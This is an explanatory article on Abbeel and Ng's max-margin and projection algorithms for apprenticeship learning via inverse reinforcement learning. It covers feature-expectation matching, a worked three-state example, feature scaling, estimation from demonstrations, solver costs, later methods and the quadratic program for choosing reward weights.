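# Max-margin and projection algorithms for apprenticeship learning

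## Matching an expert whose reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn how to act from an expert's demonstrations. It belongs to reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose a series of actions that collects as much numerical reward as possible. Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts from a reward written by a designer, but apprenticeship learning uses the expert's behaviour instead.

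*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presented two versions of an algorithm for this task, the max-margin method and the projection method. Both build a list of policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. They repeatedly pick a reward under which the expert outscores what the list has achieved so far, then compute the best policy for that reward and add it to the list. They stop when some blend of the listed policies matches certain long-run totals of the expert's behaviour to within a chosen tolerance.

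### Showing instead of specifying

Abbeel and Ng's main case was highway driving. A competent driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane and does not change lanes too often. To write a reward for driving, a designer has to give each of these a numerical weight that determines how it trades off against the others. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could state those weights with confidence. Engineers usually adjust the reward by hand until the resulting behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng considered this a serious obstacle to the wider use of reinforcement learning, based on conversations with engineers in industry and their own work with robots rather than any measurement. They gave the same motive in an encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*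 (2017). In a recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues also warn that an optimizer can exploit a badly written reward in ways the designer never wanted.

If driving is easier to show than to specify, the obvious approach is to copy the driver. Most methods before 2004 did this by applying supervised learning to pairs of situation and action to learn a direct mapping from one to the other, which is usually called behaviour cloning. Abbeel and Ng noted one exception, a robot arm that followed a demonstrated path under a reward that penalized squared deviation from it. That works when the task is to repeat a path. Following the expert's path would not help on a highway, because the pattern of traffic differs every time.

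To show the problem with copying an expert's actions, Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly from the expert's routes. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. A method that identifies what the routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, can plan a good route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Their textbook also describes how small errors accumulate in a cloned policy, because each mistake leads to a situation slightly outside the demonstrations, where another mistake is more likely.

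Researchers are still studying how severe this accumulation is and what causes it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of simulated control tasks from 50 to 450 steps and found that the shortfall of behaviour cloning depended strongly on length. The dependence was weaker for DAgger, which asks the expert to label the situations the learner itself gets into. Work from 2024 had found little such dependence on similar tasks when the class of candidate policies was rich enough to contain the expert's. The 2025 paper therefore suggests that the main cause may be a policy class that cannot represent the expert, rather than a shortage of data. If so, the case against copying is narrower than textbooks often make it, although a real driver is the kind of expert that a simple policy class may fail to represent.

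Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by learning a reward. They adopted the presupposition, shared across reinforcement learning, that a reward describes a task more compactly and transferably than a policy does. Given a reward, a planner can compute what to do in every state, including states the expert never entered. However, this requires a model or simulator of how the world responds to actions.

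### A decision process without a reward

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state for every state and action, a start distribution from which the first state is drawn, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. Removing the reward function R, which is normally part of the model, leaves a decision process without a reward.

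Discounting multiplies a reward received at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at step 0, 0.5 at step 1 and 0.25 at step 2. The value of a policy π is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, averaged over the start state and all the chance events that follow.

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each state s has k features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 listed in a vector φ(s). In the driving case, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is a vector of k weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The expert's true weights w* are unknown, and the only restriction on them is that their absolute values sum to at most 1, written ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1, which keeps every reward between −1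 and 1. A weight vector that meets this restriction is called admissible.

The linear form has a consequence on which everything else rests. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states visited under π. Then

V(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The weights are the same at every step of every episode, so they come out of both the sum and the expectation. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the expected discounted sum of the feature vector when an agent follows π, which Abbeel and Ng called the policy's feature expectations. It is a vector of k numbers that depends on the policy and the decision process but not on the reward. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every linear reward, even if they choose different actions.

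### A triangle with three corners

A very small decision process is enough to follow both algorithms from beginning to end. It has γ = 0.5, two features and a start state whose features are both zero. The three actions available there lead to states A, B and C, respectively, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). All three states are absorbing, meaning the process never leaves them.

An agent that chooses A collects nothing at step 0 and then the vector (1, 0) at every later step. The discount weights from step 1 onwards are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1, so the feature expectations of the policy "go to A" are (1, 0). The same calculation gives (0, 1) for "go to B" and (0, 0) for "go to C".

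The expert goes to A in 60% of episodes and to B in 40%, so its feature expectations are μE = (0.6, 0.4). Its true reward weights, which the learner does not see, are w* = (0.5, 0.5). Under these weights, A and B are each worth 0.5 and C is worth 0. The expert is optimal because it never goes to C, and any split between A and B earns the same expected reward.

| Policy | Feature expectations | Value under w* = (0.5, 0.5) | Value under w = (1, 0) | Distance to μE |
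|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.566 |
| Go to B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Go to C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.721 |
| Expert | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the first feature on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the three policies form a right-angled triangle with C at (0, 0), A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). The expert lies on the side between A and B, somewhat nearer to A. Points of equal value under w* form lines parallel to this side, and value increases with distance from C. Every point on the side is therefore optimal, and from the expert's position on it one can infer only that the two weights in w* are equal and not negative.

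### Why the true reward can stay unknown

Suppose that a learner has found a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, so that ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger, in absolute value, than the product of their lengths. For any admissible w it follows that

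|w·μ(π) − w·μE| = |w·(μ(π) − μE)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂ ≤ 1·ε = ε.

The last step holds because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. The gap in value between the learner's policy and the expert's is therefore at most ε for every admissible w. Since w* is admissible, the bound also holds under the true reward, even though the true reward is unknown.

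In the triangle, a policy that goes to A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10% has feature expectations (0.5, 0.4), at distance 0.1 from the expert's. Under w* it earns 0.45 against the expert's 0.5, a loss of 0.05. Under w = (1, 0) it earns 0.5 against 0.6, so its loss equals the bound of 0.1. The loss is usually smaller than the bound. The policy "go to A" is at distance 0.566 from the expert, but it loses nothing under w*, and the most it can lose under any admissible weights is 0.4, the larger of its shortfalls on the individual features.

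This matters because the true reward generally cannot be recovered from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward from observed optimal behaviour. It named the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal. The zero reward is always in that set, since it makes every policy optimal. If the expert in the triangle had always gone to A, any weights with a non-negative first entry at least as large as the second would have explained its behaviour. Abbeel and Ng still called one step of their algorithm "inverse reinforcement learning", but stated that the step need not recover the expert's reward and that the guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations.

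The inequality limits gains as well as losses, so a policy that matches the expert to within ε can do at most ε better under any admissible reward. If the expert drives carelessly, the learned policy will too. Abbeel and Ng do not assume that the expert is optimal, only that the expert is trying to do well under some linear reward, and their guarantee is always relative to the expert's performance.

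In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) define the aim as finding the policy that maximizes the smallest advantage over the expert under any weight vector in a given set. For Abbeel and Ng, the set is the ball of vectors of length at most 1. If w is in that ball, so is −w, so any difference from the expert, in either direction, counts as a loss under some reward. The smallest advantage is therefore −‖μ(π) − μE‖₂, and maximizing it means bringing μ(π) as close to μE as possible. Syed and Schapire, writing after Abbeel and Ng, allowed only non-negative weights that sum to 1. With those weights, a policy that is better than the expert on every feature has a positive smallest advantage, but someone has to know beforehand which features are good.

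The true reward may not be exactly linear in the chosen features. If it differs from w*·φ(s) by at most e in each state, either policy's value changes by at most e/(1 − γ), so the possible loss grows by at most 2e/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng describe this as a graceful degradation, which is fair for small e and moderate γ, but at γ = 0.99 the bound on the added loss is already 200e. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, also points out that matching feature expectations does not single out one behaviour, because several policies can share them. If the triangle had another state with the same features as A, the expert's 60% could be divided between the two in any proportion. This does not affect the guarantee, but it matters to anyone who wants the learner to resemble the expert in respects that the features leave out.

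That indifference is also the approach's biggest difference from copying. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study the difference in a one-step setting where a question has many correct answers and the demonstrator gives one of them. They place their problem in the line of Abbeel and Ng's work. They argue that a learner can match the demonstrator's reward without matching the probabilities with which it chooses among correct answers, and that there can be a vast number of ways to choose. They compare assuming that the reward belongs to a small known class with assuming that the demonstrator's policy does. When the demonstrator is optimal, the reward assumption is strictly weaker, and under it maximum-likelihood cloning can fail to learn while another learner succeeds.

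These theorems cover single decisions and finite classes of rewards, so they do not apply directly to the 2004 algorithms. But the linear reward is the same kind of assumption, since it restricts what counts as good and not how the expert chooses among good options. Cloning would also work in the triangle example, because there is only one decision and counting the expert's choices recovers the 60% and 40% well enough. Working with features helps when there are many states and few features, because the learner then has to match k totals instead of a distribution over actions in every state.

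### Mixed policies

The expert's point is not at a corner of the triangle, so none of the three policies "go to A", "go to B" and "go to C" can match it, but a mixed policy can. A mixed policy is a list of policies π₁, …, πₙ with probabilities λ₁, …, λₙ that sum to 1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one policy according to these probabilities and follows it to the end. Zahavy and colleagues likewise define a mixed policy as a distribution over the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

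The feature expectations of a mixed policy are the weighted average of those of its members:

μ(mixed) = λ₁μ(π₁) + … + λₙμ(πₙ).

This is because an agent that draws πᵢ follows it for the whole episode, so the expected discounted feature sum in those episodes is μ(πᵢ). The agent draws πᵢ with probability λᵢ, so the expectation over all episodes is the average of the μ(πᵢ) weighted by the λᵢ. In the triangle, drawing "go to A" with probability 0.6 and "go to B" with probability 0.4 gives 0.6·(1, 0) + 0.4·(0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4), which is the expert's point. Values average in the same way, because the value of a policy π is w·μ(π).

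A mixed policy draws one of its component policies once, at the start, because drawing again at every step can change which states the agent visits. In a corridor whose ends are each two steps from the start, one policy might always walk left and another always right, with a feature that equals 1 only at the ends. Each policy reaches an end in two steps, and so does a mixed policy that draws one of the two at the start. An agent that tossed a fair coin at every step would be back at the start after two steps half the time.

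As the probabilities vary, the feature expectations of the mixed policies fill the convex hull of the corners, the smallest convex region that contains them, which here is the triangle with its interior. For a general decision process, this region is called the feature polytope, the convex hull of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies. A process with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so the number of corners can be enormous, and listing them is impossible for a problem of realistic size. The 2004 algorithm avoids this by finding the corners it needs one at a time.

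### The loop in outline

Both versions of the algorithm take as input a decision process without a reward, the features, the expert's feature expectations μE and a tolerance ε. They follow the same six steps.

1. Pick any policy to start with, compute its feature expectations and put it on the list.
2. Update the reward weights: from μE and the feature expectations found so far, obtain a new weight vector w and a number t, the distance that still separates the expert from what the list can achieve.
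3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Compute the policy that maximizes the reward w·φ(s). This is the best-response policy for the current weights.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy.
6. Add the policy to the list and return to step 2.

The two methods differ only in step 2 of the loop, where the max-margin method solves a small optimization problem and the projection method uses a few lines of vector arithmetic. Step 4 is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the reward is known once the weights are fixed.

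In the triangle, step 4 is easy to do by eye. The best response is to go to A if the first weight is positive and larger than the second, to B if the second is positive and larger than the first, and to C if both are negative. When two corners tie, the solver may return either. If the run begins with "go to C", the list contains only the origin, which is 0.721 from the expert, so the run must continue for any tolerance below that. If ε is small, the run cannot finish until both A and B are on the list, because the expert's point lies strictly between them. The loop returns the whole list, and a separate step turns it into behaviour.

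## Features, demonstrations and the reinforcement-learning solver

Before starting the loop, the user has to choose features, collect demonstrations and supply a solver that finds the best policy for a given reward. A bad choice can leave the learned policy much worse than the expert even when the distance t falls below the tolerance.

### What the features leave out

Abbeel and Ng left the choice of features to the user and named automatic feature construction as an open problem. They pointed out that linearity is no restriction if every state-action pair has its own feature, because the weights can then express any reward. But the number of features, k, then equals the number of state-action pairs, and the learner has to match a total for each pair instead of for a short list of features.

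A short feature list can omit something the expert cares about. The triangle's two features are the A-feature, which equals 1 in state A, and the B-feature, which equals 1 in state B. Without the B-feature, states B and C have identical descriptions, and the expert's only feature total is 0.6. A mixed policy that goes to A 60% of the time and to C 40% matches this total, so the run can end with t = 0. Under the true weights, this policy earns 0.3, while the expert earns 0.5.

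### Shifting and rescaling a feature

In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to a feature does not affect the algorithm's result. The constant adds c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ) to that feature's discounted total under every policy, including the expert's. It cancels because both versions of the algorithm use only differences between feature expectations. If episodes can end at different times, the constant no longer cancels, because it is added more times under policies with longer episodes.

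Multiplying a feature by a constant matters because it stretches or shrinks one axis of the space in which the algorithm measures distance. If the user multiplies the B-feature by 0.1, the policy "go to B" has feature expectations (0, 0.1) and the expert has (0.6, 0.04). With the original features, a run that starts from "go to C" with a tolerance of 0.05 has first weights that point from C towards the expert, in the direction (0.6, 0.4), and the best response is to go to A. The best mixture of A and C is still 0.4 away from the expert, so the run continues and finds B. With the rescaled feature, the best response in the same run is again to go to A, but the remaining distance is 0.04, so the run stops. The closest mixture goes to A 60% of the time and to C 40%, which loses 0.2 under the true reward, or four times the tolerance.

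The guarantee does not cover this case because expressing the same true reward with the rescaled feature would require weights of (0.5, 5), whose absolute values sum to 5.5, so they are not admissible. The rescaling also distorts the reward that the solver receives, dividing the B-feature's influence by 100. The feature is ten times smaller and its weight falls from 0.4 to 0.04, so going to B is worth 0.004 instead of 0.4.

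Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2007, argued that the 2004 guarantee holds only if the user's scaling of the features matches the true scaling. In their example, the expert's total is c on one feature and zero on another. The learner matches the expert on the first feature and falls short by ε on the second. If the true reward weights the second feature λ times as heavily as the first, the learner's return divided by the expert's is 1 − λε/c, which falls without limit as λ grows.

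Abbeel and Ng's theorem still holds in the example, because it bounds the absolute loss and assumes that the true weights are admissible for the features as supplied. But the example shows that to satisfy this assumption, a user needs an upper limit on how much each feature could matter. Setting those limits is easier than stating the exact weights, but it is still part of the work that apprenticeship learning was supposed to remove.

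Neu and Szepesvári also compared the max-margin method with their own, which adjusts reward weights by gradient descent until the resulting policy chooses the expert's actions. They used a 10-by-10 gridworld with five randomly constructed features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. To transform the features, they multiplied the feature vector by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1. This mixes the features as well as rescaling them, but some set of weights can still express the true reward. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state.

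| Features | Max-margin, mean error | Gradient method (natural gradients), mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Transformed by a random matrix | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| Perturbed by random noise | 0.247 | 0.016 |

The noise in the last row could be up to half of a feature's maximum, so the features could no longer express the true reward exactly. The noise did far more damage than the transformation.

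The evidence on scaling alone is weak. The max-margin errors on the original features had a standard deviation of 0.148, three times their mean, so the rise from 0.047 to 0.070 could easily be chance. The error measure also counts disagreement with the expert's actions, which the 2004 algorithm is not designed to reduce. But Neu and Szepesvári favoured max-margin by scoring the best policy it found in 100 iterations. The geometric argument is stronger than the experiment, and it applies equally to the projection method, for which they showed no results.

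Overlapping features cause a milder form of the same problem. If a user includes the B-feature twice, any error on it counts twice in the squared distance, as if a single copy had been multiplied by √2. A list with six slightly different measures of collision risk and one measure of speed therefore gives collision risk more weight in the distance, whether or not the designer intended that.

Multiplying all the features by the same number scales every distance by the same factor, so the best responses and the mixture stay the same, provided that the tolerance is scaled too. A feature that is always 1 has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. When Abbeel and Ng plotted distances for their gridworld, they multiplied the feature expectations by (1 − γ), which brings every entry back into the range from 0 to 1. An entry can then be read as a share of discounted time, so 0.6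 on a middle-lane feature means that the car spends 60% of discounted time in the middle lane. At γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 on the rescaled axes corresponds to 1 in the original units, and hence to a possible loss of 1 in discounted reward.

### Estimating the expert's totals

The algorithm needs the expert's feature expectations μE as a vector of numbers, but the user has only recordings. Abbeel and Ng compute the discounted feature sum of each of m recorded episodes and take the average:

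μ̂E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γ^t φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾).

Here sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of episode i, and the hat marks an estimate. Because the features describe states, the recordings do not need to include the expert's actions.

If ten episodes are recorded in the triangle example and the expert goes to A in seven of them, the estimate is (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.141 from the true point. The learner will then match (0.7, 0.3). This loses no reward under w*, but it would lose 0.1 if only the B-feature carried reward. Such an error is normal, because ten episodes contain exactly six visits to A only about a quarter of the time. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² and to k, with an additional logarithmic factor in k.

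The inner sum runs for ever and recordings do not, so the user has to cut it off after some number of steps H. Since no feature exceeds 1, the missing part of each total is at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for H gives H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)), which Abbeel and Ng call the ε-horizon time. In the triangle, with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, H is about 4.3, so five steps are enough. The total for "go to A" is then 0.9375 instead of 1. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, H is about 687.3, so an episode needs 688 steps, compared with 44 for γ = 0.9.

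Truncation changes each feature's total by at most ε. It also changes a policy's value under admissible weights by at most ε, because the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. The Euclidean distance used in the stopping test can change by as much as √k times ε, where k is the number of features, or 0.8 for 64 features and ε = 0.1. Much of the error cancels if the user truncates the learner's totals at the same step as the expert's, at least when the two behave similarly late in the episode.

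An estimate can also lie outside the feature polytope, where no mixture of policies reproduces it. The distance t then levels off above zero, and a run with a tolerance below that level never meets the stopping condition. Abbeel and Ng covered this case in the longer version of their proof by showing convergence to a small ball around the estimate.

### Solving for a policy and measuring it

Each iteration needs one full reinforcement-learning solve and one measurement of the new policy, and errors in the two have different consequences.

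If the solver returns a suboptimal policy, the algorithm still measures what that policy does and calculates t from the measurement. The final guarantee therefore holds, but the run may make slower progress or none. In the triangle, a solver that wrongly returned "go to C" every time would leave the list and the weights unchanged forever. Measurement errors, however, weaken the guarantee. If every measured vector is within η of its true value and the estimate of the expert's vector is within ρ, a mixture that appears to be at distance t from the expert may really be at distance t + η + ρ.

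For a small problem with known transition probabilities, exact planning almost removes both errors. Abbeel and Ng used value iteration in their gridworld. It starts from any guess V(s) of the value of each state and repeatedly replaces it with

R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The guesses converge to the values under the best policy, and that policy takes the maximizing action in each state. Zahavy and colleagues suggest policy iteration, which evaluates a policy in full, switches to better actions wherever they exist and repeats. They cite a proof that it runs in polynomial time for discounted problems, although for rewards averaged over time without discounting there are processes on which a standard version takes exponentially many steps. The feature expectations of the resulting policy follow from the same kind of equation with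 φ(s) in place of the reward, solved once for each feature.

The time needed for exact planning depends on the number of states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) analyzes this time for a method that the economist John Rust proposed in 1987, which also nests value iteration inside a search over rewards. In its analysis, each sweep takes time proportional to the number of state-action pairs, and the number of sweeps grows as log(1/ε)/(1 − γ). A continuous state must first be divided into cells, and twenty cells per dimension give 400 states in two dimensions and 64 million in six. Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, which are rarely available outside textbook problems, so the user usually has to estimate them.

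A simulator can replace the table of transition probabilities. The user runs the new policy in it many times and averages the discounted feature sums, as for the expert. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Zahavy and colleagues designed a stochastic version of the projection method that accepts such unbiased estimates instead of exact values.

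Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, calculated what an approximate version costs on an ordinary computer. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any chosen state and action in constant time. With S states, A actions and a solver whose policies are within ε_RL of optimal, one iteration takes time of order

(k + SA) / ((1 − γ)⁷ ε⁶ (ε² − ε_RL)),

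apart from logarithmic factors. The dependence on k and on the number of state-action pairs is only linear. The dependence on accuracy is very steep. If ε_RL is negligible, halving ε multiplies the bound by 256, and moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten million. The formula also requires ε_RL to be smaller than ε², so a tolerance of 0.1 needs a solver accurate to better than 0.01. (Solver error raises their bound on the number of iterations as well.)

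The formula is an upper bound and gives little indication of a practical program's running time. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it already exceeds 10²² operations for each unit of k + SA. Ambainis and Lim's main subject is a quantum algorithm whose bound has the square roots of k and A in place of k and A, but depends even more steeply on ε and 1 − γ.

### Measuring policies from logged data

In medicine or finance there may be no simulator, and trying out a half-trained policy may be dangerous. The only data are then logs of what experts did, but the max-margin and projection algorithms still need the feature expectations of policies that nobody has followed.

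Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011), in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, proposed a method called LSTD-μ for this situation. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature sum of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. Researchers also call these vectors successor features. They satisfy

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[μ(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π would choose there. A logged transition supplies s, a and s′, and the policy supplies a′, so every term can be evaluated without running the policy. LSTD stands for "least-squares temporal difference": the method writes μ(s, a) as a linear combination of fixed functions of s and a, and finds the coefficients that fit the equation on the logged transitions by solving a linear system. Unlike plain averaging, it needs neither complete expert episodes nor a simulator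 for the intermediate policies.

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, estimated feature expectations with a neural network instead of a linear combination. They trained the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation and stopped when the error on held-out data was small enough. They kept the max-margin weight update from Abbeel and Ng (2004).

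The logs contain only what experts did, so they have almost no data on the states a very different policy would visit. The 2004 algorithm can start from an arbitrary policy, but with such data this would make the first estimates useless. Lee and colleagues therefore began with an imitation network that predicts both the expert's action and the next state. The network provided an initial policy close to the expert's, and its hidden layers provided the features.

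In three standard control tasks (Mountain Car, Cartpole and Acrobot), they gave each method between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations and no further access to the simulator. Their method reached near-expert performance with about a tenth of the data that LSTD-μ and another competing method needed. They then applied the method to the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Forty-six numbers described the patient in each four-hour period, and the action was one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. On held-out patients, the learned policy chose the clinicians' dose level 79% of the time, compared with 39% for LSTD-μ and 20% for random choice.

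According to an appendix, the imitation network alone scored 80%, so the apprenticeship stage, at 79%, did not improve the match with clinicians. Lee and colleagues answer that the stage is meant to find a reward that explains the decisions. Clinical experts did find the learned reward sensible. For example, it penalized doing nothing when blood pressure was low.

The result for LSTD-μ may be more informative about the loop. LSTD-μ started from the same imitation policy and features but ended at 39%, so poor estimates of feature expectations can apparently undo the benefit of a good initial policy. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, although the paper reports heavy tuning of LSTD-μ. The rival method did not converge on the sepsis data without the imitation network.

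A learner that can act in the world can collect the data that such logs lack, and can use regression to reuse old data. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study objectives that depend on how often a policy takes each action in each state, such as closeness to an expert. They analyse two ways to estimate the current policy's feature expectations. The first averages features over fresh episodes in every iteration, and the number of episodes needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε⁴. The second runs a linear regression backwards through episodes that earlier policies collected, and the number grows only as 1/ε², up to an error that depends on the policy class. Improving ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of episodes by 10,000 with the first method and by 100 with the second. Both results assume fixed-length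 episodes and also that transition probabilities are linear in known features, which is a much stronger assumption than a linear reward.

### Avoiding the repeated solves

Even with better measurement, the 2004 algorithm must solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem in every iteration. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, objected that this takes a great deal of computation in large environments, and that the results of such methods can be much worse when the solver doesn't reach the optimum. Neu and Szepesvári had raised the same problem about inverse reinforcement learning in general, including their own method. They suggested updating the weights and the policy in parallel, because a small change in the weights should cause only a small change in the solution. They proved a version of this for optimal action values, which change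 by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the reward. Parallel updates suit gradient methods better than the 2004 algorithm, whose weights can change sharply in a single update. In the triangle example, they turn from (0.6, 0.4) to the direction (0, 1).

Ho and colleagues replaced the full solve with a single gradient step. They keep one policy with adjustable parameters, find the weights under which it falls furthest behind the expert, and take a step that improves the policy under those weights. Suppose a policy in the triangle goes to A, B and C with equal probability. Its feature expectations are (0.333, 0.333), so the difference from the expert is (0.267, 0.067). With this difference as the weights, A is worth 0.267, B 0.067 and C nothing. Only A is worth more than the average of 0.111, so a gradient step makes A somewhat more likely and B and C somewhat less likely, whereas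 a full solve would switch to "always A". As the policy visits A more and B less, the weights shift towards B.

With this approach, Ho and colleagues trained neural-network policies on control problems with more than 600 continuous observations, far beyond what exact planning can handle. But they guarantee convergence only to a local minimum, a point that no small change improves, so a run may stop while still far from the expert. The 2004 algorithm avoids this problem when its solver and feature expectations are exact. Lin and colleagues also take one policy-gradient step per iteration, and they prove convergence to a near-optimal mixture of policies, but the proof relies on their assumption about transitions.

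Abbeel and Ng suggested in 2004 that a single linear program over the rates at which a policy visits states and takes actions might replace their loop. Syed, Bowling and Schapire developed such a program in 2008 for non-negative weights that sum to 1. As Ho and colleagues explain, the worst weights in that set always put all the weight on one feature, so the program only has to compare k cases, one per feature. Further constraints ensure that some policy can produce the visit rates. The program removes the loop but needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it has the same size limit as exact planning. For the ball of weights that Abbeel and Ng use, the worst case cannot be reduced to a finite list, and the corresponding problem is a quadratic program.

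*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) avoids alternating between reward and policy updates by extracting information about the reward directly from the demonstrations. It uses a diffusion policy, a model that generates actions by gradually removing noise, to learn the direction in which a small change makes an action more typical of the expert. If the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value, the value also rises fastest in this direction. The method can therefore estimate the value function from the demonstrations and then recover a reward from it, training each component only once. However, it relies on a specific model of how the expert chooses actions, which Abbeel and Ng's method does not need. It also requires continuous actions, so it could not be applied to the three-way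 choice in the triangle.

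## Choosing reward weights with a quadratic program

In the max-margin method, step 2 of the loop finds the weights that maximize the expert's lead over whichever listed policy does best under those weights.

### The optimization problem

Write μ₀, μ₁ and so on for the feature expectations of the policies found so far. Abbeel and Ng solve the following problem for a weight vector w and a number t:

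maximize t

subject to w·μE ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every policy j on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

A policy's value is w·μ, so each inequality requires the expert's value to exceed that of one listed policy by at least t. With 64 features and 30 listed policies, the problem has 65 unknowns (the weights and t) and 30 such inequalities. Solving it usually takes far less computation than the reinforcement-learning step that follows.

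If some w gives the expert a positive lead, doubling w doubles that lead. The lead would therefore have no maximum without the limit on the length of w, and the best w has length exactly 1, the longest allowed.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, had already used a linear program to find the reward that best distinguishes the expert's observed policy from others. In a linear program, the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* describes their version for recorded episodes, which also writes the reward as a weighted sum of features. The Indian Institute of Science's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show how such a program stays linear by maximizing the gap between the expert and the next-best policy, with bounds on the individual rewards.

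Abbeel and Ng bound the sum of the squared weights instead, and a sum of squares is not linear. As written above, their problem has a linear objective and a quadratic constraint, while a standard quadratic program has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A change of variable turns one into the other. If t is positive, let u = w/t. Dividing the inequalities by t gives u·(μE − μⱼ) ≥ 1, and since w has length 1, u has length 1/t. The largest t therefore belongs to the shortest u:

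minimize ‖u‖₂² subject to u·(μE − μⱼ) ≥ 1 for every policy j on the list.

The weights depend on the choice of limit. In the triangle example, suppose the list contains only "go to C", whose feature expectations are (0, 0). The expert's lead is then 0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂, and three possible limits give three different sets of weights.

| Limit on the weights | Type of program | Best w | t | Meaning of t |
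|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | Linear | (1, 1) | 1 | Sum of the differences on the features |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | Linear | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Largest difference on any feature |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | Quadratic | (0.832, 0.555) | 0.721 | Euclidean distance |

Abbeel and Ng place the limit in the second row on the expert's true weights, so a linear program would have been enough for their guarantee. They note in a footnote that their algorithm uses the Euclidean limit instead. The guarantee still holds, because every admissible weight vector has Euclidean length at most 1, but the policy has to match the expert more closely than necessary. If a mixed policy misses the expert by 0.1 on each of 64 features, the Euclidean distance is 0.8, while no admissible reward can make the loss larger than 0.1. In return, the Euclidean limit spreads the weights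 over the features in proportion to the remaining differences, whereas the limit in the second row would often put all the weight on one feature.

### Why t is a distance

The value of t is the Euclidean distance from μE to H, the convex hull that mixtures of the listed policies fill.

Start with a fixed w. The expert's lead over a mixture is the weighted average of its leads over the members, and an average is never below its smallest term. The smallest lead over the list is therefore also the smallest lead over the whole hull, which gives

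t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of min over μ in H of w·(μE − μ).

The maximum and the minimum can now change places. A general form of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved for two-player games in 1928, permits this because the expression is linear in w and in μ, and both vary over closed, bounded, convex sets. Hence

t = min over μ in H of max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of w·(μE − μ).

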